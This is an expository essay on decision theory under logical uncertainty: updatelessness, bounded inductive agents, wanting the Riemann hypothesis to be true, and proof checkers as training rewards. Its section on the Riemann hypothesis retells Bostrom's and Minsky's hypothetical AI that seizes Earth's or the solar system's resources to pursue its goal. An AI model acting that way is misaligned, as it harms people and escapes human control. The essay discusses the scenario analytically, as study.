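A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post about how to test agents on such problems, called exploration a hack. The commenter argued that an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that a good decision theory should need no more uncertainty than that. Someone else objected that nearly all algorithms for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts rely on exploration. The reply was that those algorithms explore to learn something for later rounds, whereas here the agent explores only to give its present credences a meaning.

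### A coin made of pi

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that an agent may learn information it would have been better off not acting on. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, but after the coin lands heads, paying just loses $10.

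Omega could use a digit of pi instead of a coin. If some distant digit is odd, Omega asks for $10. If the digit is even, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been odd. The agent has credence one half in each parity until it computes the digit and finds that it is odd. Omega now asks for $10, and the only argument for paying relies on a case that the agent knows to be mathematically impossible.

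Garrabrant's version avoids the earlier difficulty about exploration by making the predictor so much more powerful than the agent that it can foresee even the agent's exploration. The only thing the predictor doesn't know is one bit, b, which the agent does know. The agent takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. The best plan is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which yields $57.50 on average. But an agent that knows b is 0 can't get the reward, so it takes the $10. An agent that knows b is 1 can't change what it would have done if b were 0, so it also takes the $10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets $10 every time.

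He thinks such cases are common. Someone who wants to be able to keep a secret may have to be guarded even when there is nothing to hide, and poker players bet in ways that reveal as little as possible about their cards. He also points out that before learning b, the agent would want to bind itself to the better plan. If it could rewrite its own code, it would replace its decision procedure, which suggests that the procedure is flawed.

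In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy, or plan for responding to observations, using its prior, the credences it had before observing anything. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility by those credences, even when another action looks better given what it now knows. In the original puzzle, it pays the $10.

The first version of the theory chose one response at a time, and Dai found that this can leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red. Dai's second version avoids this by choosing the whole policy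 at once.

### Going back to before the digit

For the digit of pi, the agent needs the credences it had before it knew the digit. An agent that updates by ordinary probability theory always has these, because its present credences are its prior conditioned on everything it has observed. A logical inductor's credences are market prices that change as traders gain and lose money, and today's prices are not yesterday's prices conditioned on some new fact.

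*Universal Inductors*, a post that followed the 2016 proposal, offered some hope by describing inductors that start with no theorems and take them in only by conditioning, which looks much more like having a prior. But *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that an agent built this way is updateless about the wrong thing. It can act as though it did not know which logical theory it was in, but this is not the same as acting as though it did not know the output of a computation, such as the digit of pi.

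The agent could instead save its prices from an early day and use them to choose its policy. Demski and colleagues object that an inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so a policy based on them would be close to arbitrary. If the agent waits until its prices are sensible, it may already have computed the digit. Choosing early has the right effect when the early prices are good. An agent that does not yet know the digit would want its later self to compute it before betting on it, and to pay Omega when asked.

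They hope that an updateless agent would act on what it has since learned wherever this does no harm. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance p of heads. Paying costs 10p and gains 100(1 − p) on average, so the agent should pay if p is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. An agent that treated its own computations like the practice flips would use their results except where a predictor's reasoning gave it a reason not to.

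Nobody has shown how to build such an agent. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose that the agent's whole list of beliefs should count, so that a policy specifies an action for every possible state of belief. But on any given day an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is longer than any of these sentences, so it has no price itself. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification, Bayesian logical induction, adds rules for these longer sentences, which let us reinterpret the inductor's changes as ordinary conditioning. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further rules would give a workable theory, but they call their ideas "quite preliminary".

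Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts, adapts updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. It distinguishes observations the agent could have planned for from those it could not or did not. Learning whether a named digit is odd is easy to plan for because the plan needs only two entries. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, the agent evaluates an action by adding up its ordinary effects, its effects on the past (as when a predictor has already reacted to it), its effects on other possible situations, and a correction for mistakes that the agent's earlier self expected it to make. If the agent thinks puzzles involving these other effects are rare, the ordinary effects will probably determine what it does.

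*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* is more sceptical. It accepts that an agent with a fixed prior should be updateless if it wants only to maximise expected value by that prior. But it argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they may be stuck with bad priors and may fail to coordinate with each other.

### What a logical counterfactual would have to be

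A predictor can find out what the agent would do if the digit were odd by running the agent's program on a false report that the digit is odd. The agent's own problem is harder, because it has to work out what would follow if the digit were different when it has already proved what the digit is.

Under the usual definition, P(A | B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), which is zero over zero, and so undefined, once the agent is certain that B is false. Adding "the digit is even" to axioms that prove the digit is odd doesn't help either, because the resulting system is contradictory and proves every sentence, including that Omega pays $100 and that Omega pays nothing.

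A logical counterfactual would have to be a rule for keeping some consequences of arithmetic and dropping others. In the mugging, it would have to change the digit but leave Omega's procedure and the agent's program unchanged, even though all three follow from the same arithmetic. It would also have to be accurate in the cases anyone can check.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* turns the last requirement into a test. The agent outputs a probability distribution over results for each of its actions, and usually takes the action with the highest expected utility. The test scores the agent on the utility it earns and on how well its distribution for the action taken predicted the result. It doesn't directly score the distributions for the other actions. The post also describes a refinement of exploration in which the decision to explore depends on an early stage of the inductor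 instead of the final one, so that predictors can find out whether the agent will explore. But by the time the agent chooses, the inductor's later credences already reflect that it isn't exploring, so the untried action has negligible probability again and the original problem returns.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) asks whether solving this problem would also provide a substitute for updatelessness. It supposes that the agent trusts an axiom system to describe what would have happened under a different strategy. The agent would then believe the system's theorems about how well the agent would have done at least as firmly as its own intuition. The second obstacle therefore depends on the first, since nobody knows which axiom system deserves that trust.

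### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues do not use counterfactuals. They assign a reward only to the option the agent takes, and they judge the agent on an infinite sequence of decisions, not on any single one.

In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and estimates its reward in each round. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis gives a higher estimate than the agent in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test that hypothesis infinitely often by doing what it recommends, and the total reward from those tests must fall short of its total estimate for them by an amount that grows without limit.

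In the five-and-ten problem, let the reward be 1 for taking the $10 and 0.5 for taking the $5. An agent that always takes the $5 can't estimate more than 0.5 on average. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and has a higher estimate of 1, so the agent must keep testing it. Each test yields exactly 1, so the agent never has grounds to reject the hypothesis. A BRIA must therefore take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

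### A run on digits of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward the agent receives. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total allowance given out in each round shrinks towards zero.

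For one of their examples, suppose the agent can choose in round t between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi in position 2^t is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sure hypothesis recommends taking the 0.4 and promises 0.4. A modest hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.45, and a boastful one recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Each starts with a wealth of 1. The early digits are easy to compute, but suppose no hypothesis computes them.

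| Round | Position of digit | Digit | Highest bidder | Bid | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | boastful | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | modest | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | modest | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | sure | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | sure | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | modest | 0.45 | 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 0 | modest | 0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | 256 | 1 | modest | 0.45 | 1 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | modest | 0.45 | 1 |

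After three rounds, both hypotheses that recommend the digit have only 0.1 left. Without allowances, the sure hypothesis would win every auction from then on, and the agent would never discover that the modest one had been unlucky. In the table, the modest hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/t in each round t from round 4 on, and the others receive less. The modest hypothesis then has 0.35 after round 4 and 0.55 after round 5, so it can win again in round 6.

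If the digits behave randomly, the modest hypothesis earns on average 0.05 more per test than it promised, and it eventually builds up enough wealth that short runs of bad luck don't matter. The boastful hypothesis loses 0.4 per test on average, so it can win only after its allowance has built up, which takes longer each time. Other hypotheses promise 0.46, 0.49 or 0.499 for the digit and also earn at least that much on average in the long run, which pushes the agent's estimate up to one half.

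If the sure payment varies from round to round, the same reasoning shows that the agent learns to take it when it is above one half and to take the digit when it is below one half. We would expect the same choices from someone who thought the digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the agent makes them without a credence in any sentence about pi.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose that in every round an efficient program can find an option and compute a minimum reward the agent would get by taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA earns at least that much on average in the long run. They prove the same for options whose rewards efficient programs can't predict but whose average reward is known. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option with an estimated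 reward of 1, and never be tested.

The guarantee covers a problem in which an agent that knows every logical fact runs into a contradiction. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of each option would also know which one it would choose, and would then prefer the other. A BRIA learns to choose the first option.

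The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor reacts to the agent's actual choice. It doesn't recover the lost money in Garrabrant's version, at least if the hypotheses can compute the inductor's price. One hypothesis then recommends taking the $10 and promises $10 plus whatever the price will bring. Following this recommendation always yields the promised reward, so the agent has to earn at least that much on average, which it can do only by taking the $10.

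Other theories of learning require the agent to minimise regret, the difference between the reward it got and the reward the best option would have given. An agent that can randomise unpredictably can always do this in the long run, but Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret minimisation as a standard. In one of their examples, if the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option gives a reward of 0.25 + 0.5p and the second gives 0.25p more. Always taking the first option yields 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. Always taking the second yields 0.25 with no regret, so an agent that minimised regret would choose the policy with the lowest reward.

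When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each ends up with at least the amount it could guarantee itself regardless of what the other does. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Some pairs therefore cooperate almost all the time. Each agent considers only the reward in the current round, so this cooperation does not depend on fear of later retaliation. But the result shows only that cooperation is possible, and a pair of BRIAs may also settle on something worse for both.

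### Many decisions, or only one

Logical inductors and BRIAs both rely on a competition in which programs with poor records run out of money. A theorem prover eventually settles a bet on a provable sentence whatever the agent does, but a promise about an action's reward is settled only if the agent takes the action. The definition of a BRIA therefore requires it to test actions, whereas Garrabrant had to add exploration to his agent as a separate rule. The inductor's prices, however, also cover sentences unrelated to any reward, and they come to obey the laws of probability. The rules for BRIAs do not ensure this, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They conjecture that an inductor with some randomisation could be used to construct a BRIA.

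*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript, tries to combine the two approaches. It builds on a theorem of Demski and colleagues, which gives conditions under which an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. One condition is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. Instead of requiring this knowledge, the manuscript uses BRIAs and Bayesian logical induction to allow an error that averages out to zero over many rounds. It also requires the agent to explore if the agent must find the best policy overall.

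All these guarantees concern the long run. If someone changed an inductor's prices on the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor. A BRIA could choose badly for a million rounds and still meet both conditions if it chose well afterwards. Neither theory can guide an agent that gets a single offer, such as one choice among the envelopes for Goldbach's conjecture.

The BRIA also has to receive its reward at some point. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that in earlier decision problems of this kind, including Oesterheld's, the games pay out at a fixed time, so a bounded calculation can answer the mathematical question. For sentences about all numbers, paying the agent each day according to whether the sentence holds for the numbers checked so far can reward bets on false sentences. The paper's example is "some number is at least as large as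 every number". This is false, but a bet on it would win every day, because on day t the numbers checked are those up to t, and t is the largest of them.

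## Wanting the Riemann hypothesis to be true

In writing about artificial intelligence, the Riemann hypothesis is the subject of the best-known goal that is about a mathematical fact itself rather than money that depends on one.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another complex number. When the real part of s is above 1, the function's value is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and a standard method extends it to every other s except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of those other zeros have real part ½, and so lie on one vertical line.

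Each zero adds a correction to the estimate li(x) of how many primes there are up to x. If all the zeros are on the line, the estimate is never far off. For x = 10^18, the hypothesis implies an error of at most about 1.6 billion. The actual error is about 22 million, in a count of nearly 25 quadrillion primes.

In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement without complex numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when σ(n) is at most H + e^H × ln H for every n. When n is 12, σ(n) is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the upper bound is about 28.3. A program could search for a number that breaks this rule, just as the Goldbach program searches for a counterexample, so the hypothesis is true or false in the same sense as Goldbach's conjecture.

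### The AI that uses up the solar system

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. It turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, with an earlier version in which the AI takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

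Understanding AI retells Bostrom's story with an AI that has to prove the hypothesis. This differs from the goal of evaluating it, because an AI could still evaluate the hypothesis if it were false, but could not prove it. Someone who "wants the Riemann hypothesis" might want it to be true, to know whether it is true, or to have a proof. They might also want to act well whichever way it turns out, or want different things depending on the answer.

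### Making it true

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Then for any action a,

EU(a) = P(true | a) × 1 + P(false | a) × 0 = P(true | a).

If the agent's credence in the Riemann hypothesis is 0.98 and no action changes it, every action has an expected utility of 0.98, whether the agent turns the solar system into computers or goes for a walk. The goal therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, and the same is true of wanting Goldbach's conjecture to be true.

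Research does not help either. Suppose the agent thinks a search has a 1% chance of finding a zero off the line. If it finds one, its credence falls to 0, and otherwise it rises to 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The expected credence is still 0.98, so the agent should give up nothing to run the search. Announcing a valid proof would push the credence close to 1, but that is no reason to look for one, because the agent cannot choose whether a valid proof exists.

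Philosophers have long distinguished wishing for such things from aiming at them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, but cannot choose it. He adds that nobody deliberates about eternal matters, such as the fact that the diagonal of a square has no common measure with its side. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), took trying to get something as the basic sign of wanting it, as opposed to idly wishing for it. By that standard, our agent only wishes that the Riemann hypothesis were true.

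J. P. Day, in *Hope* (1969), analysed hope as wishing for something while giving it some probability, so a mathematician who gives the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 0.98 can hope that it is true. R. S. Downie had required in 1963 that the hoped-for thing be physically possible. A false mathematical statement is false in every possible situation, so if the hypothesis is false, Downie's condition implies that she was never hoping, however reasonable her credence.

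Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) raises a harder problem. He treats wanting something as preferring the possible situations in which it holds to the relevant alternatives. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it holds in every possible situation, as all mathematical truths do, so there are no alternatives, and wanting it to be true has the same content as wanting 2 + 2 to be 4. Stalnaker responds by treating mathematical ignorance as ignorance of what a sentence expresses. The calculation above avoids the problem by assigning credences directly to sentences.

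### Facts about the agent's own program

Some decision theorists think an agent can control certain mathematical facts. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program S that must choose an output. Another program, P, runs S and prints "yes" if S outputs A and "no" if it outputs B. Whether P prints "yes" is a fact of arithmetic, and S settles it by choosing. S's choice also settles the results of programs that compute the same output, or only its first bit, without containing S. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S inside it, which makes ordinary action a special case of this control. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) likewise advises an agent to choose as though it controlled the logical output of its own computation.

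In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) extended the idea to programs that take no input and so always give the same result. Such a program has no variable for a controller to set, but Nesov argues that an agent can still control the result if it depends on what the agent decides. He builds on Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, in which an agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I output A, this program returns 10" and takes the action with the best proven result. According to the discussion under *notion of preference in ambient control*, the agent's action is provably one of the available options, but the agent can't prove which one. If it could, the misleading conditionals of the five-and-ten problem would return.

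*Ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy* describes an agent that controls digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program made of random bits halts. If a k-bit program runs the agent and halts exactly when the agent chooses A, then choosing A makes the constant 2^−k larger than it would otherwise be.

None of this gives the agent control of the zeta function. Dai suggests that an AI could have preferences over all of mathematics, but would "optimize" only the parts that it can reason about and that depend logically on its decisions. The zeta function's definition uses only numbers and powers, and no step runs the agent's program.

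This is not quite decisive, since Dai allows one program to depend on another that it does not contain. So suppose the agent must choose A or B, and can prove that the hypothesis is true if it chooses A and false if it chooses B. Then anyone could settle the hypothesis by running the agent and seeing what it chose, so the agent's deliberation would amount to a proof or a refutation. We could write such an agent by having it search for a proof and a refutation side by side, and choose A if it found the proof and B if it found the refutation. But its choice would match the truth only because it calculated the answer. If we rewrote it to choose A because it wanted the hypothesis to be true, its choice would no longer depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

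An agent with bad credences might still believe in such a connection. Dai leaves the credences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and a faulty one could make the agent think that choosing A raised the probability of the hypothesis. Its goal would then be actionable by our definition, though nothing it did would help. Slepnev claims only to have explained an agent's counterfactuals about itself, and Soares and Fallenstein still treated logical counterfactuals as a subject for future research in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

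### Learning the answer, or finding a proof

Now suppose the agent gets 1 if its final verdict on the hypothesis is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a credence of 0.98 that the hypothesis is true, it can answer "true" at once and expect 0.98. Certainty would bring 1, so turning the solar system into computers would gain it at most 0.02. Bostrom's AI does this anyway because its utility depends on nothing else. If it also valued leaving the solar system alone at 0.03, it would answer "true" and stop.

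An agent that wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, not just for it to be true, might be 98% sure that the hypothesis is true and still think that a year's search has one chance in a million of producing a proof. It would then have nearly everything to gain from more computers. Its goal has to be that someone writes the proof down. Whether a proof exists in the abstract, as a sequence of steps from the axioms, is itself a mathematical fact, and wanting that is as hollow as wanting the hypothesis to be true.

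Wanting to understand the proof is different again. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said a machine-written draft of his November 2026 proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

### The attempt of August 2026

Three months earlier, a real system had received something close to the instruction in Bostrom's story. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician, prompted an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. By Anthropic's account, the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner prompted it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and checked ideas numerically against known zeros. Sumner mostly sent messages such as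 "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

The model proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery had introduced techniques that assumed the hypothesis, and several mathematicians had recently removed that assumption. The model combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the result, and two outside experts examined the paper at short notice.

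Even 100% would not have settled the hypothesis, because the percentage describes what happens as we count more and more zeros, and exceptions don't affect it if they become rare enough. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, since squares make up 0.1% of the first million numbers and 0.0001% of the first trillion. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic did not expect one either. The November proof started instead from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics.

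Unlike Bostrom's AI, which never stops, this one needed a person to keep it going. Anthropic suggests that the model doubted its chances because it had learned in training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. An agent that expects a computation to fail has little reason to run it. But the episode is weak evidence about Bostrom's scenario, in which an agent wants only the answer and can seize more resources. Claude was responding to prompts in two sessions. Anthropic describes no attempt to get more computing power, but the sessions did not test whether a system with that one goal would try.

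### Doubt after a proof

A proof may not satisfy an agent that wants only the right verdict on the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that the November proof is flawed. If the proof is flawed, the agent's credence in the hypothesis returns to 0.98. Its remaining doubt about the hypothesis is therefore 0.02 × 10^−6, or 2 in 100 million.

If the agent found a flaw in the proof, it would still assign the hypothesis a probability of 0.98 and answer "true". Under the one-step rule, another check is therefore worth nothing. An agent that plans further ahead would see that a flaw would reopen the search for a proof or a counterexample, which might change its answer. This plan is worth at most 2 in 100 million, but that is enough to justify another check if the agent faces no penalty for computing. Each check that finds no flaw reduces the agent's doubt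 without removing it, so the agent always has a reason to check again.

An agent that wants a valid proof has fifty times as much doubt to reduce as one that only wants the hypothesis to be true, since a flaw defeats its goal even if the hypothesis is true. It should stop checking when another check would use more resources than it is worth. Suppose a valid proof is worth 1, each check uses resources worth a billionth, and each check finds half of any remaining flaws, which the agent can then repair. If the chance of a flaw starts at one in a million, the agent should run nine checks, because a tenth would be worth slightly less than the resources it used.

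Checking cannot remove all doubt. According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if every program that verified it had an unnoticed bug. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes those guarantees as "relative to set theory", which cannot prove its own consistency.

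Trusting a proof of the hypothesis from set theory, though, requires only the fairly modest assumption that the axioms are consistent. As with Goldbach's conjecture, set theory could refute the hypothesis if it were false. So if the axioms are consistent and prove the hypothesis, it is true.

People and institutions don't stop checking a proof because they want the hypothesis to be true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

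### An engineer's bet on primes

The hypothesis can also matter to someone with a different goal. Encryption software often needs large prime numbers, so an engineer needs a way to test whether a number n is prime. If n is prime, a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, for every base a from 1 to n − 1. But composite numbers can also pass this test for some bases. For example, 561 passes with base 2, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17.

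A better test checks how the power reaches 1. Since 560 is 16 × 35, we can start from 2^35 and square repeatedly. The remainders on division by 561 are 263, 166, 67 and 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. Since 67² also leaves 1 on division by 561, 561 is composite.

No single base exposes every composite number. Miller (1976), in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, proved that some small base exposes each composite number if the extended Riemann hypothesis is true. The original hypothesis would not be enough, because the proof needs Riemann's claim to hold for a whole family of similar functions. Bach (1990), in *Explicit bounds for primality testing and related problems*, showed that on the same assumption, testing a number n requires no base above 2(ln n)². For a 300-digit number, this limit is about 954,000. Miller noted that only prime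 bases are needed, which leaves about 75,000 to test.

Michael Rabin's 1980 version of the test picks bases at random and does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis. *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018) notes that each random base has at most a one in four chance of missing an odd composite. With 40 bases, the chance of missing one is below 1 in 10^24, and the test takes about 1/1,900 of the time that 75,000 bases would. An engineer who can use random numbers should therefore choose Rabin's version, however likely she thinks the hypothesis is to be true. Konyagin and Pomerance write in *Update on Primality Testing* that real applications do not require "mathematical certitude".

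Her credence matters if she has to use a deterministic test, perhaps because she doesn't trust her source of random numbers. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a deterministic test that is always correct and provably runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. But even its conjectured running time grows as about the sixth power of the number of digits, against the fourth power for Miller's test, so for a 300-digit number it would be roughly a million times slower, ignoring constant factors. Other methods, some based on elliptic curves, prove primality faster than Miller's test and without any unproved assumption, but their programs are long and complicated, while Miller's test takes a few lines.

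Suppose the longer program would cost the engineer an extra $2,500 to write and check. If the extended hypothesis is false, she pessimistically gives Miller's test an even chance of passing a composite number at some point, which would cost $500,000. With credence p in the hypothesis, the expected loss from using Miller's test is

(1 − p) × 0.5 × $500,000 = $250,000 × (1 − p).

At p = 0.98 this is $5,000, so she should write the longer program. Above 0.99 she should use Miller's test.

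According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the November proof includes the analogous statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, so it covers the functions that Miller's argument needs. The test gives the same answers as before, but if the proof raises her credence to 0.999999, the expected loss falls to 25 cents and she should use the short program.

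Some people wanted to use it before the proof. In February, von Brederlow (2026, *Miller-Rabin prime test*) asked the developers of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, to make one of its functions public so that he could write this test. For numbers of up to 24 digits, the test doesn't need the hypothesis, because computations have shown that the first 13 primes are enough as bases.

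Konyagin and Pomerance mention a related problem on which the proof has a different effect. The task is to find, for an odd prime q, a number k such that no square leaves remainder k when divided by q. Half of the numbers from 1 to q − 1 qualify, and each is easy to check. An engineer who tries 2, 3, 5 and so on will always find one, but only the extended hypothesis guaranteed that she would find it soon. She would have used this method even before November, so the proof guarantees its speed but gives her no reason to do anything differently.

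### Wanting different things depending on the answer

Suppose an agent values paperclips if the hypothesis is true and staples if it is false, and has enough wire to make 100 of either. If its credence in the hypothesis is 0.98, the expected value is 98 for making paperclips and 2 for making staples, so it makes paperclips. Learning the answer first would raise the expected value by up to 2. This choice has the same structure as the choice between envelopes. The hypothesis affects what the engineer's choice leads to, whereas here it affects how much the result is worth to the agent. Both calculations assume that the hypothesis has a definite truth value.

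Suppose the agent values paperclips if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. If the number of paperclips it can make doesn't depend on the hypothesis, the expected utility of each action is p, the probability it assigns to the hypothesis, times the expected number of paperclips. Since p is the same for every action, the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary paperclip maker. It chooses differently only when betting on the hypothesis. It would give up a million paperclips if the hypothesis is false to gain one if it is true. If someone refuted the hypothesis, all its choices would tie, and it would have no reason to make another paperclip.

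## Proof checkers as reward signals

An agent that wants a proof of a conjecture can test every attempt with a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Researchers use proof checkers to train AI models to prove theorems. The checker's verdict becomes a reward signal, a number that determines which attempts training makes more likely.

People check proofs much more slowly than proof checkers do. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. According to Anthropic, a prize announced in 1908 for proving it drew 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. Andrew Wiles presented what he believed was a correct proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair.

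Being able to check proofs quickly doesn't make them quick to find. Suppose a program could take any statement and compute a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. Running the checker on every text up to that length would then show whether the statement is provable. This would solve the halting problem, because an axiom system that proves nothing false about programs can prove "program P halts on input x" exactly when P halts on x. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can compute such a limit, and some short statements must have enormously long proofs.

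### What the kernel checks

Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that some even number is above 100 consists of a number, such as 102, and proofs that it is even and above 100. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, as compilers routinely do.

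People usually write these objects indirectly, using short commands called tactics, such as one that starts an induction. A large program called the elaborator builds the object from the tactics, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks it. Faults in the elaborator can't cause a false proof to be accepted as long as the kernel is sound and checks everything the elaborator produces.

According to Lean's reference manual, two blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor indicate that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the formal statement matches what people meant by it.

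### Training on ones and zeros

The simplest training procedure gives a model a formal statement, has it write a proof, and runs Lean. The reward R is 1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and 0 otherwise. A common rule then changes the model's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

Σ (R(y) − b) × ∇ log P(y),

where the sum runs over the attempts y, b is their average reward, P(y) is the probability that the model gave to writing y, and ∇ log P(y) is the change that makes y more likely fastest. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, b is 0.25, so the successes get a weight of 0.75 and the failures −0.25.

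Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a more elaborate version of this method. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes the system. The researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many translations of each problem, which produced about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs one tactic at a time and learned from the ones it found. The researchers penalised it for every tactic, so training also favoured short proofs.

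At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

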